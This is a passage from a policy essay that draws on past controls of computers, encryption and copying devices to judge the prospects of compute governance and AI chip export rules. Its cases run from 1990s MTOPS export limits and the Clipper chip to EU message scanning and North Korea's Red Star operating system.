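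Two years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) was just as critical of the controls themselves, calling the system "ineffective" because a buyer could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. Engineers had built clusters from ordinary parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time, and a research centre in India had one. GAO also reported that officials and the industry generally agreed that MTOPS was out of date. The rating depended almost entirely on a processor's clock speed and ignored how fast data moved through the machine.

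"Ineffective" here means the controls could not stop a determined state from getting the computing power, though they could still make it more expensive. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were easier to build than to run, because operators without a vendor's software had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand.

The controls also failed in simpler ways. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 17 computers from an IBM subsidiary without a licence. The subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. After two years of negotiation, Russia moved the machines to a commercial computing centre. American inspectors could visit a buyer to check that a computer was where it was meant to be, but the visit did not show how the buyer used it. By January 2002 the inspectors had a backlog of about 700 visits.

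### Why the limits loosened

Computer makers lobbied for higher limits. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee challenged him to lift the controls because the company's workstations had become fast enough to count as supercomputers. That September an interdepartmental committee on promoting exports proposed raising the limit tenfold, to 2,000 MTOPS, and the government settled on 1,500 after Japan objected. The industry argued that foreign sales paid for the research that kept America ahead, and that rivals would make any sales the controls blocked.

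This pressure is hard to separate from the spread of the hardware. In August 2000 the government chose 28,000 MTOPS because the industry expected to sell an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 early the next year. Faster hardware was in fact coming, but the forecast came from the companies that wanted to sell it. The money at stake in China was still modest. McLoughlin and Fergusson put American exports of computers and components to China at $780 million in 2004, about 3% of the total to all countries.

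The government seldom showed that the higher limits were safe. A 1997 law required the president to address every significant military use of the computers newly released from control. GAO found that the president's August 2000 report covered 22 of 172 known uses. GAO asked for more thorough analysis in 2002, and its *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found that the president's report fell short of the law.

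This history suggests that controls on computing can loosen as well as tighten. Congress tightened them with the 1997 law, which made exporters give notice of sales above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries and let any of four departments require a licence. But the number of export licences for computers had already fallen from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997, and the president kept raising the performance limits.

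The government kept its legal power to control computer exports after it had stopped applying it to most computers. In January 2001 Clinton said he supported ending controls on high-performance computers, but he kept them because the 1997 law required it. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that part of the law. As the limits were loosened, private firms also had to take over some work that officials had previously done. After 1996 exporters had to screen their customers for military links and keep records of who was using their machines.

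A fixed limit also becomes stricter as computers get faster. If the limit had stayed at 195 MTOPS, it would have covered every new desktop computer by 2004. The controls stayed narrow because officials kept revising them, under pressure from companies and with no single great enemy after the Cold War.

### AI chips since 2022

In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and equipment for making them. The rule used two tests, a chip's computing performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer, responded with versions with slower connections, and a year later the department dropped the connection-speed test. It now relies mainly on total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Like MTOPS, this measure combines speed with word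 length.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which extended the controls from China and a few other countries to most of the world. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes three tiers in *The AI Diffusion Framework*. Eighteen close allies could buy AI chips without limit, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy none. Every other country, from India and Poland to Yemen, fell in a middle tier and could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips through 2027, with more allowed for companies that met strict security conditions.

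CSIS calculated that the number of chips allowed under the cap would fall as chips improved. The same amount of computing would take about 22,000 of Nvidia's next generation of chips, 13,000 of the one after, and perhaps 6,400 typical 2027 chips. A country at its cap would keep the same computing power while the leading countries gained more. The framework was designed to create this gap and keep the middle tier at least a generation behind.

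In May 2025, two days before most of the framework's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the framework, arguing that it would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. CSIS had predicted the offence, and had warned that middle-tier countries might build their own AI industry or turn to Chinese open-weight models. Companies had also objected, including Oracle, which planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, probably more than the framework allowed in one middle-tier country. An Oracle executive attacked the rule in a series of blog posts.

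In January 2026 the administration loosened the limits on China itself. According to Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, it did so as part of a plan to sell China certain chips but not others, and it attached new conditions:

- Chipmakers must check their customers' identities, much as banks do, and show that those customers check their own.
- Customers must promise not to disclose the weights of models trained on the chips without telling the US government.
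- Chipmakers must certify the physical security of their customers' customers.
- An independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no faster than the maker has reported.

This is Alexander's paraphrase of the rule, in a post that argues for chip regulation. He presents the conditions as a large step towards the controls in Plan A, and says that the people who called Plan A dystopian had not objected to these conditions. As in 1996, the government relaxed a limit on sales and required companies to collect more information about buyers.

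In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At Alexander's price of $40,000 for an H100, that would be about 4,000 chips. Some members of Congress want the hardware itself to help detect smuggling. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on export-controlled chips within six months of becoming law and require exporters to report any chip found in the wrong place.

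### Do the same forces apply?

Commercial pressure clearly affects export limits on AI chips, as it did earlier limits on computers, and it is still difficult to write a rule that engineers cannot design around. But the hardware is less widely available. In the 1990s, anyone could buy the processors used in powerful machines, because office computers used them too. Advanced AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars and come from very few factories. CSIS judged that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, was one or two generations behind. Advanced chips were still scarce when the US government loosened its rules in 2025 and 2026, so trade and diplomacy explain the change better than any loss of control over the hardware.

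CSIS cites an estimate that the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years, or grows about ninefold in six years. Chips that once counted as extremely powerful will therefore reach the second-hand market, and a limit based on performance will have to rise or it will cover much more equipment.

Which of these happens will depend on the limit's purpose. The export controls protected a lead. Once Russia could get a certain computer anywhere, refusing to sell it achieved little, and the government could raise the limit while still holding back the best machines. A government that sets a limit to prevent a dangerous AI system does not have that freedom, because the danger begins at some absolute level of ability, however far ahead the leaders are. If common hardware reached that level, a government that took the danger seriously would have a reason to tighten its control.

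The Stanford idea of controllability leads to the same conclusion. Officials in the 1990s stopped restricting exports of ordinary computers because the burden of tracking them seemed to outweigh the benefit. A government that feared human extinction would accept a far greater burden, and might decide that it could control machines its predecessors called uncontrollable. Although the MTOPS record is good evidence that export limits loosen when hardware spreads, it is therefore poor evidence that safety limits would. The record should still worry supporters of compute governance, because a safety limit that did give way to lobbying and cheap hardware would stop protecting anyone.

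### Foreign buyers and citizens at home

Nearly all these measures governed what foreigners could buy. At the height of the Cold War, an American company could buy a supercomputer from another American company without an export licence, and the October 2022 rules did not restrict domestic sales either. A state can run export controls like these for decades without gaining any power to switch off its own citizens' computers.

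The Diffusion Framework came closer to regulating computing inside the United States. American companies that wanted its general permission to build data centres in middle-tier countries had to keep at least half of their AI computing in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. They also had to notify the government when they trained a very large model. Firms took on these duties in exchange for access to foreign sites. The January 2026 conditions also required work from American chipmakers, but Alexander describes them as part of a policy on sales to China, so the customers under scrutiny are mainly foreign.

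Alexander gives one example of direct domestic control, which applied to a model rather than to hardware. The US government temporarily banned Claude Fable, made by the American company Anthropic, because it feared people would use the model for hacking and terrorism. It allowed the model's return after Anthropic promised more safeguards. The government did not need a chip register to impose the ban because Anthropic was within its jurisdiction.

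Location checks are the measure most likely to be extended from foreign buyers to citizens. The Chip Security Act was aimed at exported chips, but a manufacturer might find it cheaper to build one version for every market. American data centres would then contain chips that can report their location, and the government would only need to change the law to start collecting this data.

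## Restrictions on encryption and their effects on security

The limits on computer exports mostly affected foreigners, but US export restrictions on encryption also affected Americans. Many ended up with the weakened software that companies made for export, and researchers risked prosecution for publishing their work. In 1993 the government went further and proposed keeping copies of the keys to encrypted American telephones.

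### Why governments wanted limits

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, for instance by courier. *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), by Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University, described how two strangers could communicate secretly over an open line. In public-key encryption, each person has a public key, which anyone can use to scramble a message to them, and a private key, which is needed to unscramble it. The method relies on calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but may need longer than the age of the universe to recover them from their product. Public-key encryption is slow, so most systems use it only to agree on a temporary *session key*, and then scramble the message itself with a faster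 cipher.

Intelligence agencies objected to open research on codes because they wanted to keep reading foreign governments' messages. In 1979 Admiral Bobby Inman, the director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), argued publicly that such research could help other countries protect their messages and could expose weaknesses in America's own codes.

The police case for restricting encryption is that a court-authorised wiretap achieves little if the police cannot decipher what they record. NIST (1994), the US standards agency, said its own scheme aimed to give users very secure communications while still allowing lawful wiretaps. The British government takes the same position today. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who compared encrypted data to a suspect's home, parcels and car, which a judge can already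 let the police search. The spokesperson added that elected governments and independent judges, not technology companies, should make decisions about public safety.

It is hard to say how often encryption defeats an investigation. In 2018 the FBI admitted that it had overstated how many phones it could not open in a year. It had repeatedly claimed nearly 7,800, while press reports put the true number between 1,000 and 2,000. Even 1,000 locked phones could be linked to many serious crimes.

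### Secrecy orders and the 56-bit key

In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to a professional body for engineers to warn that its members might break arms export law by presenting encryption research at international conferences. He wrote as a private member, and the NSA denied any part in the letter. Stanford's lawyers thought the research was lawful, but they advised Hellman to present his students' papers himself, since the university could defend a professor more easily than a student.

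In 1978 the government used a stronger power, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets it forbid inventors to disclose what is in their patent applications. It sent such orders to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and to Carl Nicolai, who had helped invent a cheap voice scrambler. Both men went to the press, and the government withdrew the orders within months. The NSA then sought cooperation instead. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication.

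In 1977 the US government adopted an IBM design, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), as the encryption standard for banks and civilian agencies. Its key was 56 bits long, meaning a string of 56 zeros and ones. According to the NSA's internal history, the agency had tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Diffie and Hellman protested that this was too short. They estimated that a machine costing around $20 million, with a million chips each testing a million keys a second, could try every key in about a day. An intelligence agency could afford such a machine, though few criminals could.

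A Senate committee reported in 1978 that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), but had not tampered with the design. The agency's influence was not all harmful. Around 1990, academics discovered a way to attack ciphers and found that DES resisted it unusually well. IBM then revealed that its designers had known of the attack in the 1970s and had kept it secret after talking to the NSA. DES was therefore better protected against such attacks than outsiders had realised, but its key was short enough for a rich attacker to find by trying every possible key.

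### What each extra bit does

A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so every extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested about 90 billion DES keys a second, and found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The table shows how long a complete search would take at that speed, though on average a search finds the right key halfway through.

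| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 12 seconds |
| 41 bits | 2.2 × 10^12 | 24 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 9 days |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 430,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^20 years |

Lengthening a key from 40 bits to 128 multiplies the work of trying every key by 2^88, or about 3 × 10^26. A billion such machines would still need 120 billion years to try every 128-bit key, nearly nine times the age of the universe. A computer a thousand times faster lets an attacker search keys only ten bits longer in the same time. Defenders can therefore put their messages out of reach with almost no extra effort by choosing a longer key, so governments that wanted to read them concentrated on limiting the length of the key or getting a copy of it.

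From 1992 the US government gave quick export approval to software with 40-bit keys, which became known as *export-grade* encryption. Netscape, the leading web browser company, offered Americans a 128-bit version and everyone else a 40-bit one. Many Americans used the weak version too, because they had to prove where they lived to download the strong one. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found the 40-bit key to a Netscape message in eight days, using spare time on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Five months later, seven leading cryptographers estimated that a $400 chip could find such a key in five hours for about eight cents.

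### PGP and the Clipper chip

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. Others put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. American law classed strong encryption as a munition, so in 1993 the customs service began a criminal investigation of Zimmermann for exporting arms without a licence. The export rules did not apply to printed books, and in 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code in book form. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and turned it back into a working program.

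The Clinton administration tried another approach, key escrow. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which would give telephones an 80-bit cipher designed by the NSA and give the government a copy of the key. The system worked as follows:

1. When technicians programmed a chip, they gave it a serial number and its own secret key. They split that key into two parts. NIST held one part and a division of the Treasury Department held the other.
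2. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a session key. Each chip then sent a short block of data that contained the session key, locked with the chip's own key, along with the serial number.
3. Police with a court order recorded the call. They used another key, common to all Clipper chips, to read the serial number.
4. The police certified to NIST and the Treasury that they had legal authority to tap the line, and each agency released its part of the chip's key.
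5. The police combined the parts, unlocked the session key and listened to the call. They were supposed to destroy the chip's key when the court order expired.

Matt Blaze, a cryptographer who was then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, looks back at the scheme in a later paper, *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. He points out that a wiretapper with the government's key could read a message however strong the cipher was. The safeguard was to split the key into parts. A thief who stole one part would still face 2^80 possible keys, as many as someone who had stolen nothing.

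Splitting the key between two agencies gave weaker protection against the government itself. Both agencies belonged to the executive branch, and they released their parts on a certificate from the police without seeing the court order. Until the police destroyed the released key, it could also decrypt every call the telephone made, including any earlier calls that somebody had recorded. The Justice Department stated that its procedures gave no rights to the people whose calls it intercepted, so a suspect could not have evidence thrown out on the grounds that officials had broken those procedures.

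In 1994 Blaze found that users could evade the government's key escrow system. Each transmission carried a block of data containing the government's copy of the key, and the receiving chip would not decrypt unless this block passed a test. The test value was only 16 bits long, with 65,536 possibilities, so a user could find by trial and error a false block that passed the test but contained no usable key. This took Blaze's equipment about 42 minutes on average, which was too slow for most telephone calls but not for stored messages. The flaw let two people use the government's strong cipher without giving the government access, though it did not let outsiders eavesdrop. The criminals with the most to hide were therefore the most likely to escape the system.

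NIST replied in June 1994 that the scheme had met its basic design objective, and stressed that it was voluntary. Companies suspected that it would become mandatory. Campaigners obtained FBI papers in 1995 showing that officials had already concluded that such schemes would work only if the law required them in all encryption products. Few private customers bought the chip, and in a 1994 poll for *Time* and CNN, 80% of Americans opposed it after hearing what it did.

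### The retreat of 1996–2000

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed an arms dealer's licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the constitution does not allow the government to license speech in advance. The trial judge agreed, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one in May 1999.

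That famous decision has limited legal force because the court withdrew it a few months later to rehear the case before more judges. The rehearing never took place because the government changed its rules first. A judge dismissed the case in 2003 after officials said they would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. In April 2000, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the Constitution protects source code as speech, but did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

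Expert advice had also turned against the controls. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, studied encryption policy in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Most members received classified briefings, so officials could not say the committee lacked the facts. The committee accepted that encryption would make some investigations harder, but concluded that its wider use would do more good than harm, partly because it prevents crimes such as the theft of trade secrets. It recommended relaxing the export controls gradually without abolishing them.

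The government relaxed its restrictions in stages. At the end of 1996 it stopped treating commercial encryption as a munition and allowed companies to export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop ways for the police to recover keys. In 1998 it dropped that condition. From January 2000 companies could sell mass-market encryption of any strength to nearly every country after a single technical review, and programmers could post source code online if they notified the government.

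Several pressures led the US government to relax its export controls on encryption, and nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. The spread of foreign products was probably the most important, because it meant that the controls cost American firms money without keeping encryption from foreign buyers. A 1999 survey at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Software companies wanted foreign sales, and many members of Congress supported a bill to lift the controls. The government had also lost to Bernstein in court four months before the White House announced the final relaxation in September 1999, and it risked losing again on further appeal.

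The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires American telephone companies to build their networks so that officials with a court order can tap them, but it does not require a company to decrypt messages when only the users have the keys.

### Weak keys that outlived the law

The export limits did most of their measured damage to security after they had ended. Web servers and browsers begin each secure connection by agreeing on a cipher, and many kept supporting export-grade ciphers for compatibility with old software. In 2015 two groups of researchers showed how an attacker between the user and the website could exploit that support.

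In the FREAK attack, which became public in March 2015, the attacker altered the opening messages so that the server offered a 512-bit export-grade public key. Public keys need more bits than ordinary ones because attackers have quicker methods than trying every value. A bug in several browsers, including Apple's, made them accept the weak key although they had not asked for it. Researchers could break such a key in about seven and a half hours with about $100 of rented computing. The University of Michigan found that around 37% of websites with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable when the attack became public.

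The Logjam attack followed in May. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes how it forced connections down to the export-grade form of Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a method for agreeing on a key. The flaw was in the connection protocol, so the attack did not depend on a browser bug. Websites using this method can share the same large prime number, and most of the calculation needed to break a connection depends only on that number. After a week of preparation for one 512-bit prime, the researchers could break each connection in about a minute. The paper reports that 82% of vulnerable servers used the same prime, so this one preparation exposed connections to 7% of the million most popular sites that offered encryption.

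Both weaknesses came directly from the export rules, since engineers had created these ciphers only to comply with those rules. But the ciphers were still in use 15 years later because website owners had left them switched on and browser makers had not tested for them. There is no public evidence that criminals or spies used either attack before the researchers found it. The measurements cover only how many people were exposed, so the number harmed is unknown.

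### Wiretap systems that others used

*The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the clearest case of actual harm. In August 2004, somebody planted software in the telephone exchanges of Vodafone Greece. Ericsson, which made the exchanges, had included functions for lawful wiretaps because many governments demand them. The planted software switched on these functions and sent copies of calls to prepaid mobile phones. This let the intruders listen for months to about 100 people, including the prime minister, several cabinet ministers and the mayor of Athens. Engineers found the software in March 2005 while investigating why some text messages had failed to arrive.

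The intruders did what the wiretap functions were built to do, so the connection with lawful access is strong, but two facts qualify it. Vodafone Greece had received the tapping functions in a software update but had not bought the system that manages lawful taps and records their use, so no log showed the intrusion. A complete system might have revealed it sooner. The intruders also needed expert knowledge of the exchanges, and probably inside help. People with that much access might have managed to copy calls without the ready-made functions, though with far more work.

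In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, and whom the US government links to China, had entered American telephone networks and reached the systems that companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed in November that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people (mostly in government or politics), and copied information about law enforcement requests made under court orders. A foreign intelligence service could use this information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

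The 1994 wiretap law only partly explains these thefts. According to official advisories, the hackers got in mainly through known flaws in network equipment that companies had not fixed. Telephone companies keep call records to bill their customers, so hackers could have stolen those records even from a network with no wiretap system. The law is more closely connected to the theft of the wiretap information, because it required the companies to build the systems the hackers reached. In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted services, in which the users alone hold the keys. Other parts of the US government had for years asked companies for a way into such services.

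### Britain's demand on Apple

Apple's Advanced Data Protection is an optional setting that keeps the keys to a customer's iCloud backups on the customer's devices, so Apple can't read the backups even when a court orders it to. In early 2025 the British government gave Apple a *technical capability notice*, a secret order to maintain the ability to help investigators. Apple withdrew the setting from British users that February. The US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, expressed "grave concern" and in August 2025 announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The *Financial Times* reported in October that Britain had issued a new order that covered only British users.

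The British government refused to confirm that any notice existed until the Investigatory Powers Tribunal overruled it on 19 November 2026. The tribunal's ruling, *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), confirms that Apple received a notice and rejects the claim that admitting this would damage national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, reports the judges' remark that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew. The judges have not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, and a hearing on that question is likely in the first half of 2027. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* argues that the power is disproportionate.

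The government says that Apple has helped the police for years, that the notice only requires it to remain able to do so, and that the government never has direct access to a company's systems. Nobody has reported a theft of data that resulted from the change. But British customers cannot have this protection, while customers elsewhere could still turn it on in late November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), an article by the privacy group anoni.net. Apple's messages and video calls remain end-to-end encrypted in Britain, as TechRadar's *A victory for privacy* notes. British criminals therefore still have several ways to hide from the police.

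Secrecy also kept the public from judging the policy. Andrew Dwyer, a lecturer in information security quoted in Martin's report, argued that an order removing encryption from millions of people should not be as secret as a live police operation. Even two technical experts at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, doubted that secrecy was needed, writing in 2018 that the details of any access scheme would probably come out anyway.

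Similar proposals keep appearing elsewhere. Canada's parliament was considering Bill C-22 in September 2026. TechRadar's *Digital rights advocates urge EU to step in and save encryption* describes a letter from the bill's opponents, who say the bill would let a minister secretly order a European company to weaken products used across the EU.

### Europe's dispute over scanning messages

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse online, which critics call "Chat Control". Mondaq's *Chat Control* explains that authorities could have ordered messaging services, including encrypted ones, to scan what users send. The service could do this without a copy of anyone's key through *client-side scanning*, in which software on the phone examines a message before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted. This does not weaken the cipher, but it gives a third party a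 way to check what users write.

Over four years, the Commission lost most of this argument. The European Parliament voted in November 2023 to exclude end-to-end encrypted services. Member state governments, which negotiate through the Council, could not agree on compulsory scanning, and in October 2025 the Danish presidency proposed to drop it. This left voluntary scanning, which companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft carry out on unencrypted messages. But Patrick Breyer, a former member of the Parliament, called the Council's new position a "Trojan Horse" that would make mass scanning permanent, according to Euronews (2025).

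Voluntary scanning needs a legal exemption from EU privacy law, and the exemption lapsed in April 2026. In July the Parliament agreed to restore it until April 2028. *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (Bertuzzi and Genovese, 2026) reports that centre-left members added a last-minute amendment excluding end-to-end encrypted services, and that some supporters of privacy hoped governments would reject the whole text because of it. Governments accepted the text, with only Hungary voting against and Belgium abstaining (Council of the European Union, *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). France voted in favour but attached a statement of "serious concern" that the exclusion of encrypted messages was too broad.

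Negotiations on a permanent law were continuing at the start of December 2026. The Parliament wants only particular suspects to be scanned, with advance approval. According to a leaked German diplomatic cable summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), at least nine governments want companies to be free to search everyone's unencrypted messages for known images, new images and grooming. The negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages from the law, but on 1 December a further leak showed that the Irish presidency had proposed removing the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German bar association warned that this could permit client-side scanning, the German news site netzpolitik.org reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. The next talks were due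 on 8 December.

Child protection groups argue that delaying the law also causes harm. O’Keeffe (2026), in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*, reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove images of child abuse from the internet, warns that "children's safety online is at risk" without a quick agreement. The charity also thinks that scanning only the messages of known suspects would be a mistake, given the scale of the abuse.

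More than 600 scientists from 34 countries took the opposite side in an open letter. TechRadar's *Chat Control* reports their claim that nobody can build a system to detect new images and grooming with an error rate below a few percent. A service that carried a billion messages a day and wrongly flagged 1% of them would flag 10 million innocent messages daily. The scientists also say that people can evade the tools that match known images, or manipulate those tools to incriminate others, though the Internet Watch Foundation's chief technology officer calls such objections misconceptions. Cybernews' *Your private chats, scanned* notes that the scientists also warn of function creep, since software that looks for one kind of forbidden content could look for another. This warning is a prediction about how governments would behave, so it needs different evidence from the claim about error rates.

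### What carries over to chips

The Greek and American intrusions suggest that a system built for official access will attract other people who want the same access. Several forms of compute governance would carry this risk. A hostile state that obtained a chip register would know where every advanced chip is, and taps on data-centre traffic could expose trade secrets and users' conversations. The keys for disabling chips remotely would be an obvious target for saboteurs. In-person inspections to count chips create much less of this risk.

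The export-grade ciphers also suggest that controls can outlast the laws behind them. Browser makers fixed FREAK and Logjam with software updates. But if a government required a lock inside every AI chip and later dropped the requirement, the locks would remain until owners replaced the chips, unless the designers had provided a safe way to remove them.

The United States relaxed its encryption controls, which is evidence against the fear that controls can only grow. It did so when exporters were losing sales, a student could take the government to court, and cryptographers could publish the flaws in the government's scheme. Many countries lack these conditions. Article 18 of China's Counter-Terrorism Law requires telecommunications and internet companies to help the authorities with decryption, and Chinese companies are much less able to resist. Relaxing controls doesn't settle the matter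 in democracies either, since Britain and the EU have reopened questions that seemed settled in 2000.

Encryption software and advanced chips differ most in how easily they can be copied. One person could write PGP, and anyone could copy it for free or print it in a book, but copying an advanced chip requires one of the world's most complex factories. Controls on chips could therefore work for longer than controls on encryption did. Citizens who wanted to escape an abusive system of chip control would also have nothing like PGP, and a government would face less of the pressure that made the US government give up in the 1990s.

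The legal defence against hardware controls is also weaker. Bernstein won because judges treated source code as speech, and it would be harder to say the same of a warehouse full of processors. His argument applies better to the proposed bans on open-weight models and on research into better algorithms. These bans resemble the encryption controls much more closely than a chip register does, because trained AI models and research papers can be copied as easily as PGP. The bans could be challenged in court on the same grounds, and a single leaked copy could defeat them.

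## Control of computers and networks in authoritarian states

Authoritarian governments face much weaker opposition than American officials did over encryption, so their history gives a better idea of what happens when few people at home can challenge restrictions on computing. Such governments have controlled copying machines, personal devices and networks.

### Typewriters and photocopiers

Before personal computers, a dissident who wanted more than a handful of readers needed a machine that could reproduce text, and Soviet police kept track of those machines. Sergo Mikoyan, who edited a Moscow magazine and whose father had been a senior Soviet statesman, describes the system in *Eroding the Soviet "Culture of Secrecy"* (2001). Offices and shops had to give the local branch of the KGB, the security service, a sample page from every typewriter they owned. The KGB could then find the machine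 that had produced an illegal text by comparing the text with these samples. In one case it traced a few dozen copies of a social-democratic journal to the typewriter of an institute director's secretary. Five or six young people spent a year in jail, and the secretary, who had let her son-in-law use the machine, lost her job.

The authorities controlled photocopiers, which arrived in the early 1960s, more by restricting access. Mikoyan at first needed his director's signature to copy articles for his own magazine. In 1987, staff at the newspaper *Moscow News* needed signed permission from an official who looked over the material first, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Xerox, KGB, and other tidbits*. Some got into the locked office after hours and made copies anyway.

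People at Mikoyan's institute bribed the printing staff, and when the director issued stricter orders, the bribes went up. KGB agents tested printing offices by trying to use the machines without a pass, and often succeeded. But the illegal copies Mikoyan knew of at his institute were of philosophy and popular songs, and he recalls no one there copying a politically dangerous text. The rules may therefore have deterred dissidents even though people constantly evaded them, and much of the burden fell on researchers, who lost time. Dissidents mostly relied on typists, who made a few carbon copies at a time and passed them to readers who typed more. Russians called this underground literature *samizdat*, or self-publishing.

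In Romania, a decree that took effect on 28 April 1983 required citizens to register their typewriters with the police. Its stated purpose, according to Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter*, was to prevent people from typing anti-communist leaflets. Shops did not sell typewriters, and owners had to register them every year and explain why they needed them, according to the Associated Press's *From typewriters registered with police to smart phones* (2014). The Eighth Hungarian Tribe (1983), an émigré magazine fiercely hostile to Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, reported that police also took a "fingerprint" of each machine. The CIA's *Purpose of Decree of 9 July 1950 Requiring Owners of Typewriters* (1950) describes an earlier Romanian order to register typewriters and duplicating machines.

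Underground publishing was weaker in Romania than in Hungary, Poland or Czechoslovakia. Radio Romania International's *The Underground Press in Communist Romania* (2016) attributes this to the country's political police, which it calls the most repressive in the bloc, and describes the typewriter register as one of their tools. The register's effect is hard to separate from that of informers and wiretaps. Hungary also controlled copying machines strictly, and HVG, a Hungarian news magazine, reports that ordinary citizens had access to fewer than a dozen photocopiers in the early 1980s. Hungary's underground press was still livelier than Romania's, so the harshness of the police probably mattered more than the number of machines.

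Romanians also used media that the register did not cover. The philosophy teacher Erno Borbely got banned texts from Hungary, Austria and France, and hoped to send his own writing to Western radio stations for broadcast back into Romania. Smugglers brought in Western films on videocassette. According to The New Republic, one translator, Irina Margareta Nistor, dubbed more than 3,000 of them between 1985 and 1989. Six years of typewriter registration did not prevent the revolt of December 1989, which relied little on typed material. Crowds and then the army turned on Ceaușescu, and his regime fell within about ten days.

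### North Korea's computers and phones

The Soviet and Romanian police had to work out which machine had produced a text. In North Korea, some computers record this automatically. They run Red Star, an operating system that the Korea Computer Centre, a state institute, developed from the free system Linux. Version 3.0 leaked in 2014. Two German security researchers, Florian Grunow and Niklaus Schiess, analysed it and presented their results at a hackers' congress in Hamburg in December 2015.

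They found three functions that work together:

- *Marking files.* When somebody plugs in a USB stick, the system can add a hidden mark to the documents, pictures and videos on it, sometimes before anyone opens them. The mark contains the serial number of the computer's hard disk in encrypted form. If the file moves to another Red Star computer, that machine adds its own mark, so the file carries a list of the machines it has passed through.
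- *Deleting files.* A program that looks like a virus scanner compares files with a hidden list of patterns and deletes any that match. The patterns seem to include Korean and Chinese words. The researchers suspected that the program searches for forbidden texts, but they could not confirm it.
- *Protecting itself.* If a user alters certain system files, the computer restarts, and it may go on restarting until it is useless. Even a user with full administrator rights cannot simply switch off the marking program.

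With enough marked files, police could reconstruct who had passed a film to whom. *Analysing Red Star OS's mysterious binary*, a separate examination of the marking program, Joshua, also found code that deals with video discs. The Soviet sample sheets could identify only the typewriter that produced a text, but the marks can also identify its readers.

The researchers acknowledged that they had never been to North Korea and knew the system only from leaked copies. The marking sometimes failed. They ran Red Star for about two days and did not see it send anything to a central server, though they thought updates from inside the country might add such functions. They found no obvious backdoor, and the system came with a program for encrypting files, whose security they could not judge. Reuters noted at the time that most computers in the country still seemed to run Windows XP, so Red Star may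 be better evidence of the state's intentions than of the average user's experience.

North Koreans pass foreign films and news to one another on USB sticks and memory cards, which leave no trace on a network. Nat Kretchun, an expert on foreign media in North Korea, saw Red Star as part of an effort to update surveillance for such technologies, according to a Reuters report quoted by Boing Boing (2015).

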